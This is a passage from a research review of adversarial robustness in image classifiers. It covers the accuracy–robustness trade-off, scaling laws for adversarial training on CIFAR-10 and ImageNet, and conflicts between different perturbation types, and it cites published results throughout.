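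More recent theory covers narrower cases. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies similar geometric arguments to random convolutional networks, so it leaves open what adversarial training can achieve.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect adversarial examples to mistakes on noisy images. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat, and that adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value causes an error with probability μ. The distance from the image to the boundary is then

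−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. Noise of this strength typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.54, so a 1% error rate at that distance implies an error more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

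The assumption of a flat boundary is unnecessary for noisy images. By a theorem about normal distributions, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the boundary's shape. The theorem does not cover the clean image. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception to the general pattern, because adversarial training made it robust to small changes without improving its accuracy under noise.

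A robust network must be extremely accurate under noise, but this does not imply that it must be less accurate on clean inputs. If the decision boundary is flat, keeping the nearest error 0.5 away from a clean image requires an error rate of about 3 in 10 million under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Training on noisy images did not come close to this. With σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% accurate on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

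Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, but adversarial examples existed almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Low error on clean data was not enough to prevent them. Restricting attacks to the data manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect.

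### Separated classes

A classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
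|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are separated only if one excludes a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The MNIST classes are separated even at ε = 0.3.

Suppose a classifier stores every image that can occur in each class and assigns an input to the class that contains the closest one. An attacker who moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of its own class. If the classes are 0.212 apart, the image is at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the classes overlap, because the strong feature sometimes disagrees with the label and the weak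 features can take any value.

Constructing this classifier requires far more knowledge than any training set provides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the full distributions, which could contain closer pairs. Separation is also easy to achieve under the ℓ∞ norm, because two images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that learning a robust linear classifier can require many examples even when the classes are well separated.

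Yang and colleagues' results suggest that poor generalisation accounts for a large part of the loss in clean accuracy. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.84% on training images and 83.51% on test images, compared with 100% and 93.81% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training therefore reduced clean accuracy by about 10 points on test images but hardly at all on training images.

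Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both accuracies rose, the network without dropout had not reached a limit where improving one must lower the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise.

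### Clean accuracy lost to a finite sample

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how extra training examples can raise clean error even when every example is labeled correctly. They study linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data, the learner chooses the set with the smallest norm.

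Suppose the true weights for two input values are 1 and 0, and a learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its training data. The data so far leave both weights undetermined, so the learner sets both to 0. A new training example then has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 1. The weights must now sum to 1, so the learner sets both to 0.5, which makes the first weight more accurate and the second less accurate. If new inputs have a variance of 1 in the first value and 10 in the second, with no correlation between them, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. One more example that determines both weights would reduce the error to zero.

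In this account, robust training lowers clean accuracy when the sample is small and the learner has a bias toward small weights that doesn't suit the data. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues report a compatible result for classification in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. When data are scarce, the type of penalty on the weights matters more as the perturbations grow.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on different numbers of images and found that the extra clean error from adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and lowered it when they were plentiful. Both experiments stop at the size of existing datasets, so neither shows what would happen with unlimited data.

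Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training removes the loss of clean accuracy in their regression setting. The method first trains an ordinary classifier and uses it to label new images, then trains a robust network on both the original and the newly labelled images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
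| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

With the extra images, PGD training still lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points relative to ordinary training on the same images, down from 7.9 points without them. TRADES still lowered it by 6.7 points, down from 11.2.

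The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the attack. For rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. There was presumably no loss because natural photographs already vary in these ways.

### Changing the definition of robust error

The robust risk compares the prediction on an altered image with the label of the original. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object that this can penalise a perfect model. Suppose an ambiguous image has a 90% probability of being a cat, and an allowed alteration lowers it to 60%. A model that gives exactly these probabilities is right about both images, but the robust risk penalises it for not giving 90% on the altered one. Training to minimise this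 risk therefore favours models whose predictions change too little when an image is altered.

They propose a measure called SCORE. If p gives the true label probabilities and q the model's, the two measures are:

- Standard robust risk: E[ max_(x′) KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]
- SCORE: E[ max_(x′) KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

The only difference is that SCORE uses the true probabilities at the altered image. A perfect model has a SCORE of zero.

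Nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs, so Pang and colleagues relate SCORE to quantities that training can use. When a true distance replaces the KL divergence, they prove

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

where R is the standard robust risk and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the perturbation set. Reducing R helps until it reaches C. After that, the lower bound on SCORE rises. In a one-dimensional simulation with C of about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at roughly that point, which Pang and colleagues offer as a possible explanation of robust overfitting. Their practical method replaces KL divergence with squared error. It ranked among the best on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when trained with a million synthetic images.

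The new definition removes the trade-off in Zhang, Xing and colleagues' example, where the label switches every ε. It matters much less for clear photographs, because if a change of 8/255 leaves the correct label certain, C is zero and the perfect model minimises both measures. The lost clean accuracy on such images must have another cause, and the gains from squared error may too.

### Sensitivity to the input distribution

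Altering a dataset's images can change robustness even when the images keep their meaning. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) made several versions of MNIST by smoothing the digits or turning them pure black and white, and several of CIFAR-10 by pushing colour values towards their extremes. They trained and tested separate networks on each version, with the usual attack limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks had similar clean accuracy on all versions of a dataset, but adversarially trained networks differed significantly in robust accuracy.

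How much clean accuracy a network loses by becoming robust therefore depends on both the objects it must recognise and how the images represent them. The limit ε on the size of the attack stays fixed while the colour values move closer together or further apart. When every value is near 0 or 1, a network can undo a small attack by rounding, as in the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the best possible classifier became more robust or adversarial training worked better on some versions of the images.

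### Costs for individual classes

Average clean accuracy can hide larger losses in particular classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ten-step PGD at ε = 0.03. They also tried adding labels for the transformation applied to each image during training.

| Training | Average clean error | Standard deviation across classes | Error under 40-step PGD |
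|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% | 15.65 points | 94.06% |
| Adversarial | 32.18% | 17.78 points | 70.32% |
| Adversarial, with extra labels | 26.70% | 16.76 points | 32.70% |

Adversarial training increased the differences between classes, but by much less than it increased the average error. Amerehi and Healy found a similar pattern with corrected ImageNet labels, so mistakes in the original labels do not explain it. Training with the extra labels recovered almost half of the lost clean accuracy with the same images and network, which suggests that much of the loss came from the training method.

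The robust figures are less reliable. The ordinary network still classified about 6% of images correctly under attack, although stronger attacks usually reduce the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. An adversarial error of 32.70% would also be unusually low for ImageNet at this ε, and Amerehi and Healy reported no AutoAttack test.

Simply giving weak classes more weight during training may not help. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes earlier work in which adjusting class weights reduced overall performance.

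### Which premises hold for natural images

The assumptions behind the general impossibility results fit photographs poorly. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their density is far too high for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues to apply at the usual perturbation limits. The measurements on CIFAR-10 are also consistent with much higher robust accuracy than current networks achieve. Classes in the standard datasets are separated, apart from a few bad images, but this shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists.

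Tsipras and colleagues' premise is harder to rule out. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people already classify images accurately and ignore imperceptible changes, so no trade-off should remain with unlimited data. But Tsipras and colleagues had pointed out that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. Making a network robust could then mean losing the last few points of clean accuracy, even if people show that high accuracy and robustness are compatible.

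The current loss of clean accuracy is larger than that argument implies is unavoidable. Dropout, extra images and changes to the training labels have all recovered clean accuracy without reducing measured robustness, so much of the loss comes from the training method and the limited sample. No experiment has yet shown whether the rest would disappear with better methods and more data.

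## Whether more data and compute close the gap

If the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy exists because the training sample covers too little of the distribution, more images should narrow it and eventually close it. If fragile features cause the gap, or if the perturbation set lets an attacker change what an image shows, the gap should stop narrowing however many images researchers add. On CIFAR-10, extra images have raised robust accuracy a great deal, but clean accuracy has also risen, and a gap of about 20 points remains.

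### The record on CIFAR-10

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) took the first large step by using robust self-training to add unlabelled images to the training set. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used images from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into images. Wang, Pang et al. (2023) switched to a better diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) combined three generators with a larger network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer.

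The table gives accuracies at ε = 8/255. All but the last row come from the RobustBench list that Croce and colleagues maintain.

| Network | Extra images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | Unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 points |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | Generated | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.6 points |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | Generated | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |
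| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | Generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | Generated | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.8 points |

These networks differ in design and training as well as in data. Gowal and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2020 by training the same large architecture with and without extra images. It reached 57.14% robust accuracy with only CIFAR-10's own images and 65.87% with additional ones, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy fell from 28 points to 25. Network size matters too. With generated images, a much smaller ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, only slightly more than the large network reached without extra images.

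Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. They measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% | 20.3 points |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% | 26.3 points |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% | 22.0 points |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 20.6 points |
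| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% | 20.9 points |

Generated images added about 17 points to both clean and robust accuracy, so the gap stayed about the same. A small share of generated images was enough to recover most of the clean accuracy, while robust accuracy kept rising until they made up most of the data. We would expect this if robustness needs more examples than clean accuracy, as Schmidt and colleagues argued. The results are weaker evidence that enough data would close the gap.

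The public leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 and Wang, Pang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100, where their network has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues did better on both datasets but is not on the list. *VanillaBench* reports 75.28% robust accuracy for a different CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse, but RobustBench lists that network at 73.10%, so it probably does not hold the record.

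### ImageNet and web-scale training

The RobustBench list is a poor guide to the record on ImageNet. Its best entry has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at ε = 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already beaten the previous ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points with a very large vision transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images.

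Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the compute needed for training by shrinking the images. According to the results published with their code, the network processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then about 45 million at higher resolutions. The attacks in training took only two or three steps. The network reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, a gap of about 13 points. A smaller transformer trained the same way had the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy.

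Training on generated images can reach a similar level. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, although they had to suppress oscillations in the loss that led to overfitting. Large-scale adversarial training also helps networks that connect images with text. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained such a network adversarially from scratch instead of adapting an already trained one, and improved on the best previous ImageNet robustness by about 20%.

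The ImageNet gap looks smaller than the one on CIFAR-10 partly because the attacker is allowed to change each colour value by only half as much. The networks with record scores combine more data with larger models and new training schedules, so their scores do not show how much the data contributed.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. To fit one for robustness, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once. They also trained one network on 300 million images from their three best generators.

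They varied the quality of the images as well, and measured it by Fréchet inception distance, or FID. This compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and is zero for a perfect match. Their seven generator settings had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. The main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The loss L is the TRADES loss on the test set, which covers both clean and altered images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E′ is a floor that neither can remove. B′ and E′ depend on image quality. With the fitted constants, the formula becomes

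L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse images raise the lowest achievable loss and reduce the share of the loss that more images can remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs with their best generator, then used three other settings to fit the two exponents on FID. The formula predicted the losses for two settings left out of the fit.

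To turn losses into accuracies, they fitted a straight line:

accuracy under PGD = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

We can apply both formulas to the network with 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy. It had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different images. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The predicted loss is therefore about 0.70, and the predicted accuracy under PGD is about 74%. The actual accuracy under PGD is probably about 75%, since AutoAttack usually lowers accuracy by about a point more than PGD does.

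The floor accounts for most of that loss. An infinitely large network with unlimited images from the same generator would have a loss of 0.56 and an accuracy of about 84%. With perfect images, the floor drops to 0.48, which gives the plateau near 90% accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

Progress toward the plateau is extremely slow. Even if network size and the number of images grow in the best proportion, ten times as much compute removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Each training update takes about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training, because a ten-step attack comes before it. Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations in total, or about 1.4 × 10²¹ for the record network.

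Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. By their formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion perfect images, which would reach an accuracy of about 89%.

According to the formula, earlier record networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same compute that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used, a network less than a third the size of theirs reached 71.59% adversarial accuracy, almost a percentage point higher.

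Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and no real ones. It reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. Robust overfitting cannot explain the remaining gap of more than 21 points, because a network that never sees an image twice gains nothing from memorising it. Thin coverage may still explain part of the gap, because the generator learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its output is not a fresh sample of real photographs.

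### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The plateau depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted the lowest loss at each level of compute with a simple power law, which has no floor. For one of their best generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's floor of 0.56 for those images. That loss corresponds to an accuracy of 88%, compared with 80% from the main formula and 79% from a third one. The three forecasts already span 9 points at a level of compute far below 10³⁰.

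The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is even more fragile, because the curve is nearly flat at that point. Lowering the target from 89% to 88% cuts the required compute by a factor of about 1,200. When Bartoldson and colleagues refitted the main formula with some runs they had excluded, the floor moved from 0.48 to 0.49. Taken at face value, this change raises the compute needed for the same accuracy more than ten thousandfold.

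The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. The line fits the observed networks closely, but it cannot hold at losses below 0.34, where it would give accuracies above 100%. No network has an accuracy near 90%, so we don't know where the relationship stops being linear.

All the fitted networks were also WideResNets, trained with one method on one dataset. The scaling law may have different constants for vision transformers. Wu, Song and colleagues' smaller transformer beat Wang, Pang and colleagues' network despite having a third as many parameters, and their larger one gained almost 3 points when they trained it five times as long. Neither result contradicts the plateau, since 74.97% is well below even the 84% limit for current generators. The scaling law is good evidence that this recipe improves slowly with compute, but much weaker evidence for where improvement would end or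 what a different recipe could do.

Adversarial training of language models may scale better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained spam classifiers of several sizes, built on the Pythia language models. It measured how much compute adversarial training needed to keep the success rate of GCG, a gradient-based attack on text, below 10%. That compute grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, while pretraining compute grew in proportion to model size. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much compute for adversarial training. Training with a weaker attack that substitutes random tokens did not reach the target at any size. But these results cover only classifiers facing one attack on one task, and a fixed target of 10% cannot reveal a plateau in robustness.

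### Images that no longer fit their labels

Robust accuracy assumes that an allowed alteration never changes the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their research group labelled the altered images and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, also labelled the altered versions.

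An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse, for example, looked like a different animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

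The people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the plateau in their scaling law, and conclude that the attack definition makes a perfect score impossible.

The invalid images are important evidence, but the match at 90% is less convincing. It comes from only three colleagues, who had a stake in the result. They also scored only about 25 points higher on the originals, misreading roughly a tenth of them before any attack, so some of the errors came from tiny, unclear photographs. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. A different network would also have produced different altered images, so there is no reason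 to expect the human figure to match the floor in the formula.

The invalid images cannot account for most of the gap. The record network got 632 images wrong before any attack and another 1,997 under attack. Even if all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, they would explain only about 7 points of its 20-point gap. Removing the invalid images from the test raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

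That correction may also be too generous. AutoAttack reports one successful perturbation for each image, and another might fool the network without changing what people see. To show that an image should be excluded, researchers would have to search for such a perturbation and fail to find one. The finding is compatible with Yang and colleagues' measurement that images from different classes lie far more than 2ε apart, because an altered horse can look like a dog to people even if no dog photograph in the dataset is close to it.

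A network that matched people's robust accuracy might still draw the boundaries between categories differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched an image generator's output for pictures that two classifiers labeled differently, each with high probability. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 such pictures.

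Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority choice among other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design guarantees an average of about 50% for the classifiers, because exactly one of the two must agree with each choice. None of the four did clearly better than the others, which the design did not guarantee. In a stronger comparison, 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Since the pictures were chosen to divide robust networks, these figures are weak evidence of how often people and networks disagree on ordinary photographs.

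### When more data widens the difference

Extra data can also increase how much clean accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be robust. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study the difference in loss on clean inputs between a robust model and an ordinary one, which is separate from the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy.

A case with a single feature shows how the difference can grow. Let the feature have mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, with standard deviation σ. A learner gives it a weight w between −1 and 1, and scores y · w · x on an input x with label y. If m is the average of y · x over n training examples, the two learners choose as follows:

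- The ordinary learner maximises w · m, so it picks 1 if m is positive and −1 if m is negative.
- The robust learner maximises w · m − ε|w|. It picks 1 if m is above ε, −1 if m is below −ε, and 0 in between.

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the average scores on clean test inputs are as follows. The best possible score is 1.

| Training examples | Ordinary | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
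| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Against the weak attacker, the difference grows from 0.01 to 0.11 and then shrinks to 0.02, because the robust learner needs more examples to establish that the feature is strong enough to survive the attack. Against the strong attacker, the difference keeps growing towards 1, and the robust learner eventually gets worse in absolute terms. Noise in a small sample often makes the feature look stronger than it is, so the learner uses it, but with many examples the learner estimates its strength more accurately and stops using it because the attacker can overwhelm it.

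Chen and colleagues prove that these two regimes exist for any number of independent Gaussian features. If ε is larger than every feature's mean, the difference grows with every added example. If ε is smaller than all the non-zero means, the difference first grows and later shrinks. When all the features have the same mean and spread, it is certain to grow while

n < max( 3/2, 2 · log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²

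This threshold grows without bound as ε approaches μ, so a dataset of any size can fall within the first stage. Chen and colleagues also state that the difference in the strong regime tends to 2μ per feature. By their definitions, the limit should be μ because the robust learner's weight settles at zero, but the pattern of growth is the same.

In the strong regime, which is a version of the fragile-feature account, more data only makes a feature's fragility clearer. Real datasets probably contain both kinds of feature, but the model, with its linear score and independent features, is too simple to show the proportion.

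Experiments on CIFAR-10 look more like the later stage of the weak regime. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the training set grew. The best robust transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, a point above the ordinary network on RobustBench. But the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* reaches 99.5%, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks trail it by an average of 5.85 points. To find out whether this difference is still shrinking, researchers would have to train ordinary and robust versions of the same network on the same growing set of images.

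## Whether robustness extends to attacks and inputs not trained on

The min-max formula limits the damage from perturbations in one chosen set, applied to inputs from one distribution. It gives no guarantee about a larger ε, a different norm, a rotated image or a photograph taken in fog.

The competing accounts imply different results for attacks and inputs not used in training. On the worst-case view, robustness may end at the edge of the perturbation set, and the remedy is to train on a larger set. If fragile features are the problem, training on one kind of perturbation may increase vulnerability to another, because one attack may easily reverse a feature that another cannot. More data would not remove that conflict. If each attack creates its own domain, robustness should carry over mainly between attacks that produce similar images. If the training sample covers too little of the distribution,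 networks should lose robustness on inputs unlike the training images, and more varied training inputs should restore it.

### Perturbation types that conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. They used the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature usually equals the label and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. They considered both the ℓ∞ attacker and an ℓ1 attacker, which can change a single feature by up to ε or spread changes totaling at most ε across several features.

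In the earlier example, 10,000 weak features had means of 0.03 and −0.03 in the two classes, and an ℓ∞ attacker who moved every feature by 0.06 reversed only the weak ones. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move the strong feature from 1 to −1, but spreading that budget over the weak features would shift their average by only 0.0002. A classifier can resist the ℓ∞ attacker by using the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by using the weak ones. It cannot resist both, for the following reason:

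1. Let the ℓ∞ attacker lower the weak features of every positive example by 0.06. The strong feature is still usually 1, and the weak features now have a mean of −0.03.
2. Let the ℓ1 attacker reverse the strong feature of every negative example. The strong feature is now usually 1, and the weak features still have a mean of −0.03.
3. These two groups have exactly the same distribution, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 100%.
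4. The same holds with the classes swapped. The average error rate under the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or shifts. A rotation or shift can move the strong feature to a position that normally holds a weak one.

The conflict is much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could use either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 changes on each image, and to 8.7% when the attacker could use either ℓ∞ changes or a rotation and shift. They then trained new networks on whichever of the two attacks caused the higher loss on each image. Accuracy rose to 61.1% for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 pair and 65.7% for the pair with rotations and shifts.

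Without any conflict, accuracy on the first pair could have reached 66.2%, the level of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 attacks alone. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 points, far less than leaving ℓ1 attacks out of training had. The jointly trained networks had 100% accuracy on their training images, so the remaining errors came from poor generalisation. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features that withstand both attacks. If so, fragile features and thin coverage are parts of the same problem.

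On MNIST, joint training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks failed because the networks again learned brightness thresholds. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but PGD cannot find those changes because the gradient is zero below it. Accuracy looked high under gradient-based attacks but was only 52% under gradient-free attacks. Training on strong iterative attacks can therefore produce gradient masking too.

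A network trained on two kinds of attack separately can still be vulnerable to combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attack that uses part of its budget for ℓ∞ changes and the rest for rotations and shifts. It lowered the accuracy of the jointly trained CIFAR-10 network from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of the MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about 3 points. This may be because networks are often roughly linear close to an image, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that such mixtures gain nothing against a linear classifier.

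In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) attribute the conflict to the different distributions that the attacks create. They observed that a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks loses much of its robustness to them after one pass of training on ℓ1 examples. Their method trains on the worse of the two attacks and adds a penalty when the network's outputs for the two altered versions of an image differ. The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly under the original attack, to preserve the network's existing robustness. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 53.3% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, and the best ImageNet network reached 29.1%.

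The method's success does not show that the explanation is correct, because two attacks nearly always induce different distributions, whether or not one network can withstand both. In the artificial data, robustness to one attack conflicts with robustness to the other because each attack reverses the features that a classifier needs to withstand the other.

### A perturbation set based on perception

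A defender could also replace the separate norms with one set that contains every change too small for people to notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, approximated this set with a distance called LPIPS. To compare two images, they pass both through a network, rescale the activations in each layer, and join them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

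Training then follows the usual min-max formula, but the attacker may make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance below a limit. Laidlaw and colleagues checked this distance against human judgement by showing people about 2,800 pairs of images and asking whether the two images in each pair looked the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

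The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 1 in ℓ2. Spatial attacks bend the image slightly, and recolouring attacks shift its colours. An image counts in the "all four" column only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
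| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

The ℓ∞-trained network was more robust to recolouring than to the attack it was trained on, but had almost no resistance to spatial changes. Perceptual training gave more robustness to the four attacks together than training directly on all four, and took about a quarter of the time. On a hundred-class version of ImageNet, accuracy under five attacks together was 0.5% after ℓ∞ training, 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 32.5% after perceptual training.

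Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as robustness to unseen attacks, because perceptual training used none of the attacks in the combined test. But the perceptual set is so broad that it nearly contains the others. Almost every image that an ℓ2 or spatial attack could alter successfully was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. The gain mostly supports the worst-case view that training on a larger set protects against more attacks, and does not show that robustness extends beyond the set.

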